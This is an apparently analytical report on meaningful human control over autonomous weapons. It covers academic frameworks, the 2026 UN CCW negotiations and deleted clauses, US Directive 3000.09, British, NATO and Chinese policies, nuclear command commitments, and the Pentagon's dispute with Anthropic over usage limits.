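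Compatible representations would be another problem, because the commander thinks of a radar as part of a missile battery with a crew, while the software represents it only as a pattern of pulses. A decoy can transmit the same pattern. To meet the condition of explicit links, the armed forces could keep records that connect each strike to the people who approved the radar list and ordered the launch.

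### Effect, command and teamwork

Boardman and Butcher (2019) put more weight on whether a person can change the outcome. As Liu and Xu summarise their definition, people have control if they can make informed choices in time to influence the system, and so bring about a desired result or reduce harm now or in the future. The munition's operator can do this before launch by changing the area or the list. After launch, the operator can do it only if they learn of a change and get an abort signal to the munition before it dives.

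Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", which they adapt from mission command. They use Australian military doctrine, which treats control as authority over part of what subordinates do, and command as a broader concept that includes responsibility, decision-making and leadership.

Suppose the aircraft in the example turn back after 40 minutes. A soldier who knew the attack was meant to protect the aircraft, and saw them leave, would have good reason to hold fire. The munition would keep searching for another 80 minutes unless someone aborted it. The commander therefore has to translate the attack's purpose into limits the machine can follow, for example by ending the mission when the aircraft are expected to have passed.

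Hepworth and colleagues argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. That criticism applies to proposals for constant supervision, but not to the tracking and tracing conditions, which allow control from a distance.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose that a person and an AI system learn from each other and adjust how they share authority. Their model combines adjustable autonomy, several layers of oversight, feedback in both directions and joint decisions. The AI's authority changes at the rate

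0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Maathuis and Cools set the starting values at 0.40 for trust, 0.25 for shared awareness and 0.35 for uncertainty, so authority initially rises at a rate of 0.18. Doubling the weight on uncertainty would cut that rate to about 0.09.

Maathuis and Cools tested the model in a simulation with no human participants. In the scenario, planners consider a cyberattack on the air defences of a coastal city that could also cut hospital data links. The model's proportionality score was positive for only 44% of the one-hour planning window, or about 26 minutes, so the planners had to delay or change the attack. This figure depends on the values that Maathuis and Cools assigned. The model also assumes that military advantage depends partly on the AI's authority, so reducing that authority lowers the score by design. Since the law has no formula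 for proportionality, a positive score would not show that an attack was lawful.

Adjustable autonomy is still useful for the munition. The designers could require it to request approval if it detected an unfamiliar signal near its target. They would also have to decide what it does if jamming blocks the reply, as with any weapon that depends on a radio link.

### Objections and replies

Critics have long called the phrase "meaningful human control" vague. Article 36 replies that governments would still have to say which kind of control they meant if they used "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" instead. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) say that the phrase's "constructive ambiguity" makes dialogue easier. UN negotiators have since turned to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is hardly more precise.

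Ambiguity does not help an engineer build a munition, though it may help diplomats. The lists of conditions are an improvement because engineers can use them to work out what to ask. However, much of the vagueness remains in words such as "adequate" and "sufficient", and none of the lists specifies how old the images of the area may be at launch.

Horowitz and Scharre object that strict conditions would rule out weapons that people have long accepted. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control asked that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to stop an attack quickly. Catapult crews had neither, and at least 30 countries have air defences that can fire without a person approving each shot.

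One reply is that a catapult's stone lands within seconds, near where the crew aimed it. The munition may select its target two hours after launch, so its users need more information, or a way to stop it, to have comparable control. Long acceptance of a weapon also doesn't prove that people control it well. Horowitz and Scharre consider supervised air defences to be under meaningful control, yet they also cite the Patriot shootings of 2003 as a real example of a failure for which nobody may be responsible.

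Control over a modern attack is also spread across an organisation. In the example, an analyst compiles the radar list, engineers test the sensor, the commander chooses the area and the operator launches the munition. Horowitz and Scharre answer that armed forces already work this way. In a planned air strike, lawyers, staff and commanders choose the target and a pilot attacks it, and each person is accountable for their own part.

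That answer is weaker if the mistake arises between the parts. For example, the analyst might list a type of radar that some civil airfields also use, expecting the commander to avoid airfields, while the commander assumes that the list contains only military types. Because each relies on the other to exclude civil radars, the munition dives on a civil airfield.

This could be a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar case, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one then has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires.

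Arguments by two philosophers suggest that gaps in responsibility may be hard to avoid. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people cannot fairly be held responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour they could not predict or control. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it would be unjust to blame the programmers, the commander or the machine for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon.

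Roff and Moyes reply that the law should treat such weapons as tools, so that existing rules can apply to the people who use them. Commanders are responsible for crimes they order, but they are responsible for failing to prevent crimes only if they had "effective control" over their subordinates. The same principle can apply to a munition only if the commander could control it. Roff has also compared advanced weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to locate mines. A handler who fails to train an animal properly may be guilty of neglecting a duty, even without intending harm.

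Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, whereas some civil liability requires only a simple form of causal control. The victims at the airfield might therefore have a claim to compensation even if no court could convict anyone.

The opposite danger is that blame falls on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If the munition hit a radar next to a clinic, investigators might find that the operator had a working abort button and did not press it, although nothing on the screen showed the clinic. The tactical director whom an Army board criticised after the second Patriot shooting may have been in a similar position.

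Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues address this problem by requiring that a person's responsibility match their ability and authority. Investigators would have to ask what the operator could see, how much time was left and whether the orders allowed an abort. If the operator had no real chance to prevent the strike, responsibility would have to lie with the people who planned the mission or designed the weapon.

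### Where the proposals agree

The main proposals all require more than a person in the loop. Someone must understand what the weapon is likely to do in the particular place where it is used, the weapon's design must make that understanding possible, and someone must be accountable for the result.

Proposals differ on who must exercise control and when. Roff and Moyes require human judgment at the tactical level for each attack. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether control should apply to the rules of engagement, the individual attack or the weapon's design. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept control by a suitable person anywhere in the chain of design and use.

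Some see meaningful human control as a way to ensure that people comply with the existing law of war, while others see it as a separate legal requirement. On the second view, a munition without such control would be unlawful even if it never hit a civilian.

Roff and Moyes start from the premise that people broadly consider force without any human control unacceptable. The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues supports this only in part. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in the survey, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in the UK, where it was 3.89. The question described a defence system that destroys enemy units on the battlefield, and a munition that searches for targets might get less support.

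Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was associated with lower support for this use but was almost unrelated to support for military AI overall. Belief that AI benefits society was a much stronger predictor.

### Conditions that carry over to infrastructure

Most of these conditions also make sense for a power grid or an air traffic control centre. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that human control matters wherever life and physical integrity are at stake. The three types of limit in the SIPRI report have close equivalents in a grid, where engineers use settings to restrict what a relay can do, crews cut back trees near power lines, and control-room staff supervise the network.

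A requirement for human judgment before each action does not transfer well from military operations to critical infrastructure. A protective relay has to act before anyone could approve it, and disconnecting a short circuit does not normally require anyone to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Tracking is a better test. The relay should disconnect a line with a short circuit and leave a heavily loaded but safe line connected, and engineers can check both cases in advance.

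Tracing is harder when several organisations choose the settings. Before the Iberian blackout, Spain's voltage limit for the grid left almost no margin below the levels at which some generators could switch off. The people who chose each limit may have understood it well, but someone also needed to understand and take responsibility for how the limits would interact.

Matching responsibility to ability is as important in a control room as in a weapons crew. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that operators have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make this check unduly difficult. On the night of the Überlingen collision, the Zurich controller's equipment did not show that his visual conflict warning was missing, so it would have been unfair to blame him alone for not knowing.

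## What states have agreed on human control of weapons at the United Nations

Governments have discussed human control of weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. A formal group of government experts took over the talks on autonomous weapons in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

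On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report that calls for "control and human judgment" over these weapons. In November the member states asked it to write an international instrument in 2027 and 2028 but did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding. No CCW protocol yet requires meaningful human control, and the September report creates no new legal duties.

### Which systems the text covers

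The report covers only systems that can identify, select and engage a target by themselves. Maven and Lavender only propose targets, so it does not cover them. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) makes the same distinction in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which treats AI that points out objects to a human operator as assistance.

The group's mandate covered autonomous weapons, so it did not try to write rules for software that only recommends. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, had argued that the talks should also consider technology that contributes to targeting without making the final decision. The events of 2024 to 2026 strengthen that argument, because the new text would have added nothing to the law of war that already applied to the reported 20-second checks in Gaza and the strike on the school in Minab.

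Systems that can work in more than one way are harder to classify. Just before adoption, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that the wording depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, Patriot seems to count even while its crew approves each shot, because its automatic mode needs no approval. But a manufacturer could keep a weapon outside the text by designing it to always require a button press, even if the person pressing the button knows nothing about the target.

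In den Bosch also distinguished between specific targets that people have picked and types of target. The text may not cover a weapon sent against a particular formation that its users have identified, but it covers one that chooses among objects of a given type. The Ukrainian pilot who marks a point and lets his drone find a vehicle nearby therefore seems to be using an autonomous weapon, unless he had one particular vehicle in mind.

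The final version could still cover some decision-support software if it is networked with a weapon. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which the international lawyer Aurel Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!, takes to mean parts that a weapon needs to work. The final version covers components "operating together". Sari thinks sensors and analysis software might now count as parts of an autonomous weapon if they feed it information, and that states might then have to review their legality as they do for new weapons. In den Bosch maintained that the new wording means the same as the old.

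### What happened to the control clauses

In den Bosch revised the group's draft repeatedly over three years. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (2025), listed control measures that resembled some of the academic conditions. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, compared a June 2026 version with the final report and found that the final report lacked several of the earlier safeguards. Where the magazine lists no deletion, the table gives the position during the last week of talks.

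| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | A human assesses legal obligations within a responsible chain of command | Still in the chair's proposal in the last week |
| Foreseeable effects | No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | Deleted |
| Types of target, duration and area | Users limit the scale of the operation, including all three | Still in the chair's proposal in the last week |
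| Number of engagements | Users limit how many the weapon undertakes by itself | Deleted |
| Mission parameters | The system cannot significantly change them without a human | Accounts conflict |
| Deactivation | People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can disable or destroy itself | Still in the chair's proposal in the last week |

Accounts conflict on whether the clause on mission parameters survived. Hankyoreh 21 lists it among the deletions, but a few hours before adoption Turkey put on record its interpretation of a paragraph on those parameters. Turkey said the paragraph allowed a weapon to act by itself, for example to navigate or protect itself, within parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. Delegations may have removed the clause that evening, or a weaker version may have survived.

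The deleted clause on foreseeable effects caused one of the sharpest disputes. Israel wanted to remove the requirement to anticipate effects and keep only the requirement to limit them. It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm using the information available, and that unexpected things often happen in battle. The United States objected that the clause duplicated another that allowed states to use the weapons only in accordance with international law. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the drafts without objection and fully reflected existing law.

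The clause required only what the law already requires, which, as Israel rightly says, does not include perfect foresight. If the United States is right that the clause was a repetition, deleting it changes nobody's duties. The clause was still useful guidance, because a commander could learn from it that an unpredictable weapon is a reason not to attack, which is less obvious from a general instruction to obey the law. Some of this idea remains in the final report. In den Bosch told member states that the report requires people to be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

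The limit on the number of engagements also divided the delegations. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the last week of talks, Norway accepted that the phrase "scale of operation" already covers the limit but wanted to name it anyway, because requiring a new authorisation after a certain number of attacks is a practical way to keep a weapon within its commander's intentions. Nigeria and the ICRC agreed, while Denmark welcomed the limit's deletion. If a commander launched 20 munitions over a province, such a limit would determine how many could strike before someone reassessed the situation.

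The ICRC wanted two rules that were not in the July draft either. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it is hard to think of realistic combat in which they would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The second rule would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus may be a lawful target only while it carries troops, and a weapon could strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

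Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures on the list were requirements or examples. The ICRC considered all of them necessary, although their details would vary, and pointed out that the list set no maximum area or duration. Israel described them as practical tools for particular circumstances, and Canada and Finland did not regard them as a set of obligations either. Norway thought the chair's wording made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan was prepared to accept that: "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either." Such wording helps diplomats reach consensus, but a state that always limits a weapon's flight time and a state that rarely does could both say they follow the text.

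### Why the order of three words mattered

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the summer the drafts referred only to "human judgement and control". In the last week, In den Bosch dealt with context in a separate paragraph and proposed "control and human judgment". "Human" had described both nouns, but in the new order it clearly describes only judgment.

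Pakistan warned that readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. A year earlier, it had defined judgment as applying the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and control as the ability to act on the resulting decisions by starting, stopping or changing an attack. It wanted judgment to come first because judgment determines what control is for. Human Rights Watch (2026) also asked the group to attach "human" to both words.

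Israel supported the new word order because the older phrase, read as a single concept, might suggest that a person has to control the weapon continuously. In its view, people can also exercise judgment when they design a system, set its limits or plan a mission. The United Kingdom added that not all control is human, since armed forces control their weapons partly through technical and organisational measures, but that a human has to make the legal judgments.

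The United States had objected to the combined phrase since at least 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* summarises its argument that the phrase was new, that the law of war did not require it and that states did not agree on what it meant. The United States wanted the group to spell out the existing rules and specific measures for following them. Its objection to a vague standard is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the final report had kept all the specific measures.

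The new order matters less if the text later assigns control to people, as In den Bosch's proposal did. Under that proposal, humans would exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with the law. Pakistan and Norway feared that a determination before launch would then be enough. Israel worried instead that the sentence might require a human determination for each use, and preferred to require only that the use be lawful.

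Ireland proposed that people must also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the operation. Singapore considered this impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Finland noted that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack, although an autonomous weapon's own software might still be able to.

Norway replied that Ireland's wording did not require constant direct control. If the law requires a new judgment at some point, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that time. Pakistan distinguished care, meaning how a commander behaves, from capacity, meaning what a commander can do. In the example of the radar-seeking munition, a commander may have checked the area carefully before launch and still be unable to react when a radar moves next to a clinic. That commander has satisfied a rule about care, but a rule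 about capacity would require a way to learn of the move and intervene, or else the choice of a shorter flight or an emptier area.

The ICRC took a position between these views. It thought that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This standard suits air defence better than a demand for constant supervision, because a crew can set limits beforehand.

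A state's preferred word order did not reliably indicate how much control it would accept. China called human control the core of the paragraph and supported the original order, but it wanted to delete the references to duration and geographical scope, since different battles require different measures, and to require deactivation mechanisms only "as needed". Denmark would accept either order if the rest of the text made clear that using these weapons always requires some human involvement.

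States settled on the phrase "control and human judgment." Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

### Predictability and explainability

The June draft required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain the operation of an autonomous weapon to a sufficient degree. According to Hankyoreh 21, none of these terms appears in the final report.

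Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as traceability and explainability were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied that the terms were already used in AI and robotics. The representative proposed defining predictability as the ability to reliably anticipate a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use, and explainability as the ability to understand them. Traceability would mean recording and preserving the weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct what happened.

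Turkey argued that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for a system that learns. Pakistan agreed but said nobody was asking for absolute predictability. Italy defended traceability and explainability as ways to find biases in a system and prevent unintended attacks. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, had argued in its March *Statement on Box V* (2026) that users' understanding of how a system works is a key part of meaningful human control.

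The Nottingham definitions largely resolve the complaint that the terms were unclear. They do not settle how much predictability is enough, since a detector that does well in tests can still produce mostly false alarms where real targets are rare. Explainability may be even harder to guarantee, because an AI model's own explanations can be misleading.

Traceability has fewer such problems because it mainly requires good records, and losing it may matter most. The head of PEACEMOMO, a South Korean peace group that observed the talks, told Hankyoreh 21 that the deletion weakens the basis for finding out what went wrong after an accident. At least for the weapons the text covers, a duty to keep records would make it harder for armed forces to say, as the US military did about an earlier airstrike, that they cannot tell whether they used AI.

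### The November decision

Austria complained after the September session that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria still considered the report a solid basis for negotiations, as did Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The CCW's Review Conference was to decide the next step in November.

In a committee of the UN General Assembly on 29 October, 163 countries voted for negotiations, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", so a vote in favour did not commit a country to a binding treaty.

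Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject at the conference, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years to complete a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) identifies the seven states that led the push for a binding protocol as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They argued, along with most participating governments, that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind.

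The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia held that existing law already governs autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections. At the preparatory meeting, it had said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that these weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Turkey did not want the group's work to become the basis for a binding instrument. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept and supported developing rules within the convention.

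On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two years to write an instrument and postponed the decision on its legal form until the drafting is complete. The group may recommend a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots criticised the result as diluted, although it counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Before the conference, the group had urged states to reject any mandate that did not specify the outcome, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

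The mandate goes beyond discussion by requiring the group to produce a text by a set date. But the states that prevented a treaty mandate in November can also prevent a treaty in 2028. The CCW adopted its most recent protocol in 2003. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined those treaties, and if both stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind two of the countries most likely to use such weapons.

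The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026. Instead, for at least two more years, states will largely decide for themselves what human control requires beyond the existing law of war. This is close to what Russia proposed.

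## National military rules on human judgment, including nuclear weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is the most detailed public national policy on autonomous weapons. It replaced a 2012 version. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year.

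That deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public one. Lawmakers may learn of a new version before the public does. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the defence secretary must explain any change to the congressional defence committees within 30 days.

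### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central rule is that designers must let a weapon's commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force. The Congressional Research Service explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but the weapon can then select and attack targets without a human in the loop. The radar-seeking munition could meet this rule even if nobody could recall it after launch.

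Since "appropriate" excludes so little, the testing rules matter more. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Testers could jam the munition's satellite navigation and see whether it still stays inside its 20-kilometre square.

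The display must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will perform. A clearer display might have prevented the second Patriot shooting of 2003, when an order to make launchers ready caused one to fire. The directive sets no maximum error rate. Instead, an under secretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The table applies the rules to some examples.

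| System | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a target that the pilot selected | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles | No, because it is a local defence against objects |
| Munition that searches for radars and attacks one | Yes |
| Jammer that selects enemy radars by itself | No, because it is non-lethal and causes no physical damage |
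| Approved weapon retrained for very different targets | Yes, a new review |
| Cyber weapon or mine | The directive does not apply |
| Software that only proposes targets | The directive does not apply unless the software counts as part of a weapon |

The exemption for supervised defences is understandable, since ships and bases have needed them for decades. But it covers the kind of system that has repeatedly shot down friendly aircraft. Exempt weapons must still pass the tests, though they do not need a further review by people outside the programme.

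The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has been actively involved in armed drone use. LawAI lists a provision on waivers among the notable parts of the defence act for fiscal year 2026.

### Software, staff and the planned revision

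CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published while the update was pending, argues that the directive should cover software that commands weapons as well as the weapons. A program that chose targets and assigned drones to them without human intervention would fit the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, even if each drone only flew where the program sent it. CSIS says that in practice people still take the definition to mean the drone or munition.

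This reading of the definition is sensible and would close a gap, but it would not cover Maven as the Pentagon has demonstrated it, because a user orders each strike. The UN text has the same limit. Just Security favours a smaller revision that tightens the existing categories, which people often confuse.

The department also needs enough staff to apply the directive. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy, but the office in charge of that work had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers the same investigation by Congress's watchdog. Officials acknowledged that AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the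 guidelines.

Their workload will probably grow. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters by October 2027. The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

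The directive is department policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) to put requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law. A Senate panel has approved rules on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The law already requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

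### British, NATO and Chinese wording

The British government's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can mean supervising the weapon live or setting its limits beforehand. The British phrase therefore permits much the same weapons as the American one. The main difference is that the UK describes a class of weapon it considers unacceptable, while the US describes a process that a weapon must pass.

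The UK also has broader rules for military AI, set out in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024). They cover AI throughout the defence ministry, including software that only gives advice. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and refer serious ones to more senior people. Each major part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for this work.

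NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means, among other things, that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are political commitments, and each member still decides which weapons to approve.

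In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China defined an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, attacks regardless of conditions and targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable. China describes acceptable weapons as ones that remain under human control and that people can suspend at any time.

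Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five characteristics, and one that attacked regardless of its target would already be unlawful. The definition also leaves many weapons in neither class. The table shows how the four wordings would probably apply to three cases.

| Case | US directive | UK policy | NATO principles | China's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-seeking munition that nobody can recall | Allowed after senior review | Allowed if the limits set before launch are sufficient | Hard to reconcile with governability | Neither unacceptable nor acceptable |
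| Munition that searches for enemy soldiers and can be recalled | No specific ban, but needs senior review | No specific ban | No specific ban | Not unacceptable |
| Software whose targets a person approves in 20 seconds | Probably outside the directive | JSP 936 applies but sets no minimum time | Principles apply but set no minimum time | Outside the definition |

The third case matters most for how armed forces use AI now. British and NATO rules at least give officials grounds to ask whether 20 seconds is enough. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" but do not set a minimum time either.

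### Legal review of weapons whose software changes

A separate duty applies to every new weapon, autonomous or not. When states study, develop, acquire or adopt one, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires them to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The UK and China are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

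Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether users can direct it at military targets. A soldier with a rifle chooses the target of each shot, but whether an autonomous weapon can be directed at military targets depends largely on its software. The lawyers therefore need test results as well as a description of the weapon. States rarely publish these reviews, and many have no known regular procedure for them.

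A review of a rifle remains valid as long as the design stays the same. Software can change after a review because its developers update it or it continues to learn in use. Even unchanged software can become less reliable if the enemy adopts new decoys or the weapon moves from a desert to a town. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) treat it as a familiar lesson from Ukraine that battlefield technology changes too fast for armed forces to keep up.

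Suppose developers want to show that a munition mistakes a civil radar for a military one less than once in 1,000 encounters. They need about 3,000 test encounters without a mistake to be 95% confident. If they update the software every week and repeat the full test each time, they need 156,000 encounters a year. A simulator could run that many but a test range could not, so the result would depend on how realistic the simulator is.

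Directive 3000.09 requires further testing after any change made since the initial operational tests, but it requires a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. The comparison is with the approved version, not the previous update, which matters because 50 small updates could add up to a different weapon without any one of them seeming significant. Armed forces could also stop a weapon from learning after deployment, which would make it easier to review but slower to adapt.

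### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear commitments are stricter. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons or stop using them. The United States, Britain and France made a similar joint commitment that year in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

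The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and assessment. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a president might have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. Even if a human made that decision, it could rest on a false warning from an unsupervised machine. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more.

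The statement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024 was narrower. They affirmed the need to keep human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" but did not mention warning systems. The statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification, but both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting, so either can hold the other to it.

Trump's memorandum has since rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance, which had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove the human from these nuclear decisions. The White House ordered a replacement policy and a classified annex within 90 days, but the public memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. The rescission does not mean that the US has automated any part of a launch. Congress stated in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle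 of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision.

Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, and he called the agreement one of the major achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also said that superintelligence, which the administration uses to mean advanced AI in general, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

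Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a broader aim that is not limited to military decisions, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

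Bessent's wording goes further than the 2024 statement in covering conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones. He did not mention a nuclear launch, but it would surely count as a major military action. His wording would still allow autonomous weapons in smaller actions, and "involved" could describe someone who approves a list of targets without reading it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

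A supplier can also try to restrict autonomous weapons through its contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later asked the companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its terms but refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

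Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but said that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude or any similar model for this purpose. Anthropic and the Pentagon were therefore arguing about future uses and who should decide on them.

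On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from working with it. The Pentagon had up to six months to phase out Anthropic's products, which would explain how Claude could still have been running inside Maven when the war on Iran began the next day.

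The military was concerned that a supplier might restrict a system that troops relied on. Trump's June memorandum addressed this by prohibiting any company from having the ability to disable such a system, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* links this clause to the dispute and notes that it applies even if a company has safety concerns. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year.

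Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, with different results. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism and not a response to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Her order permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

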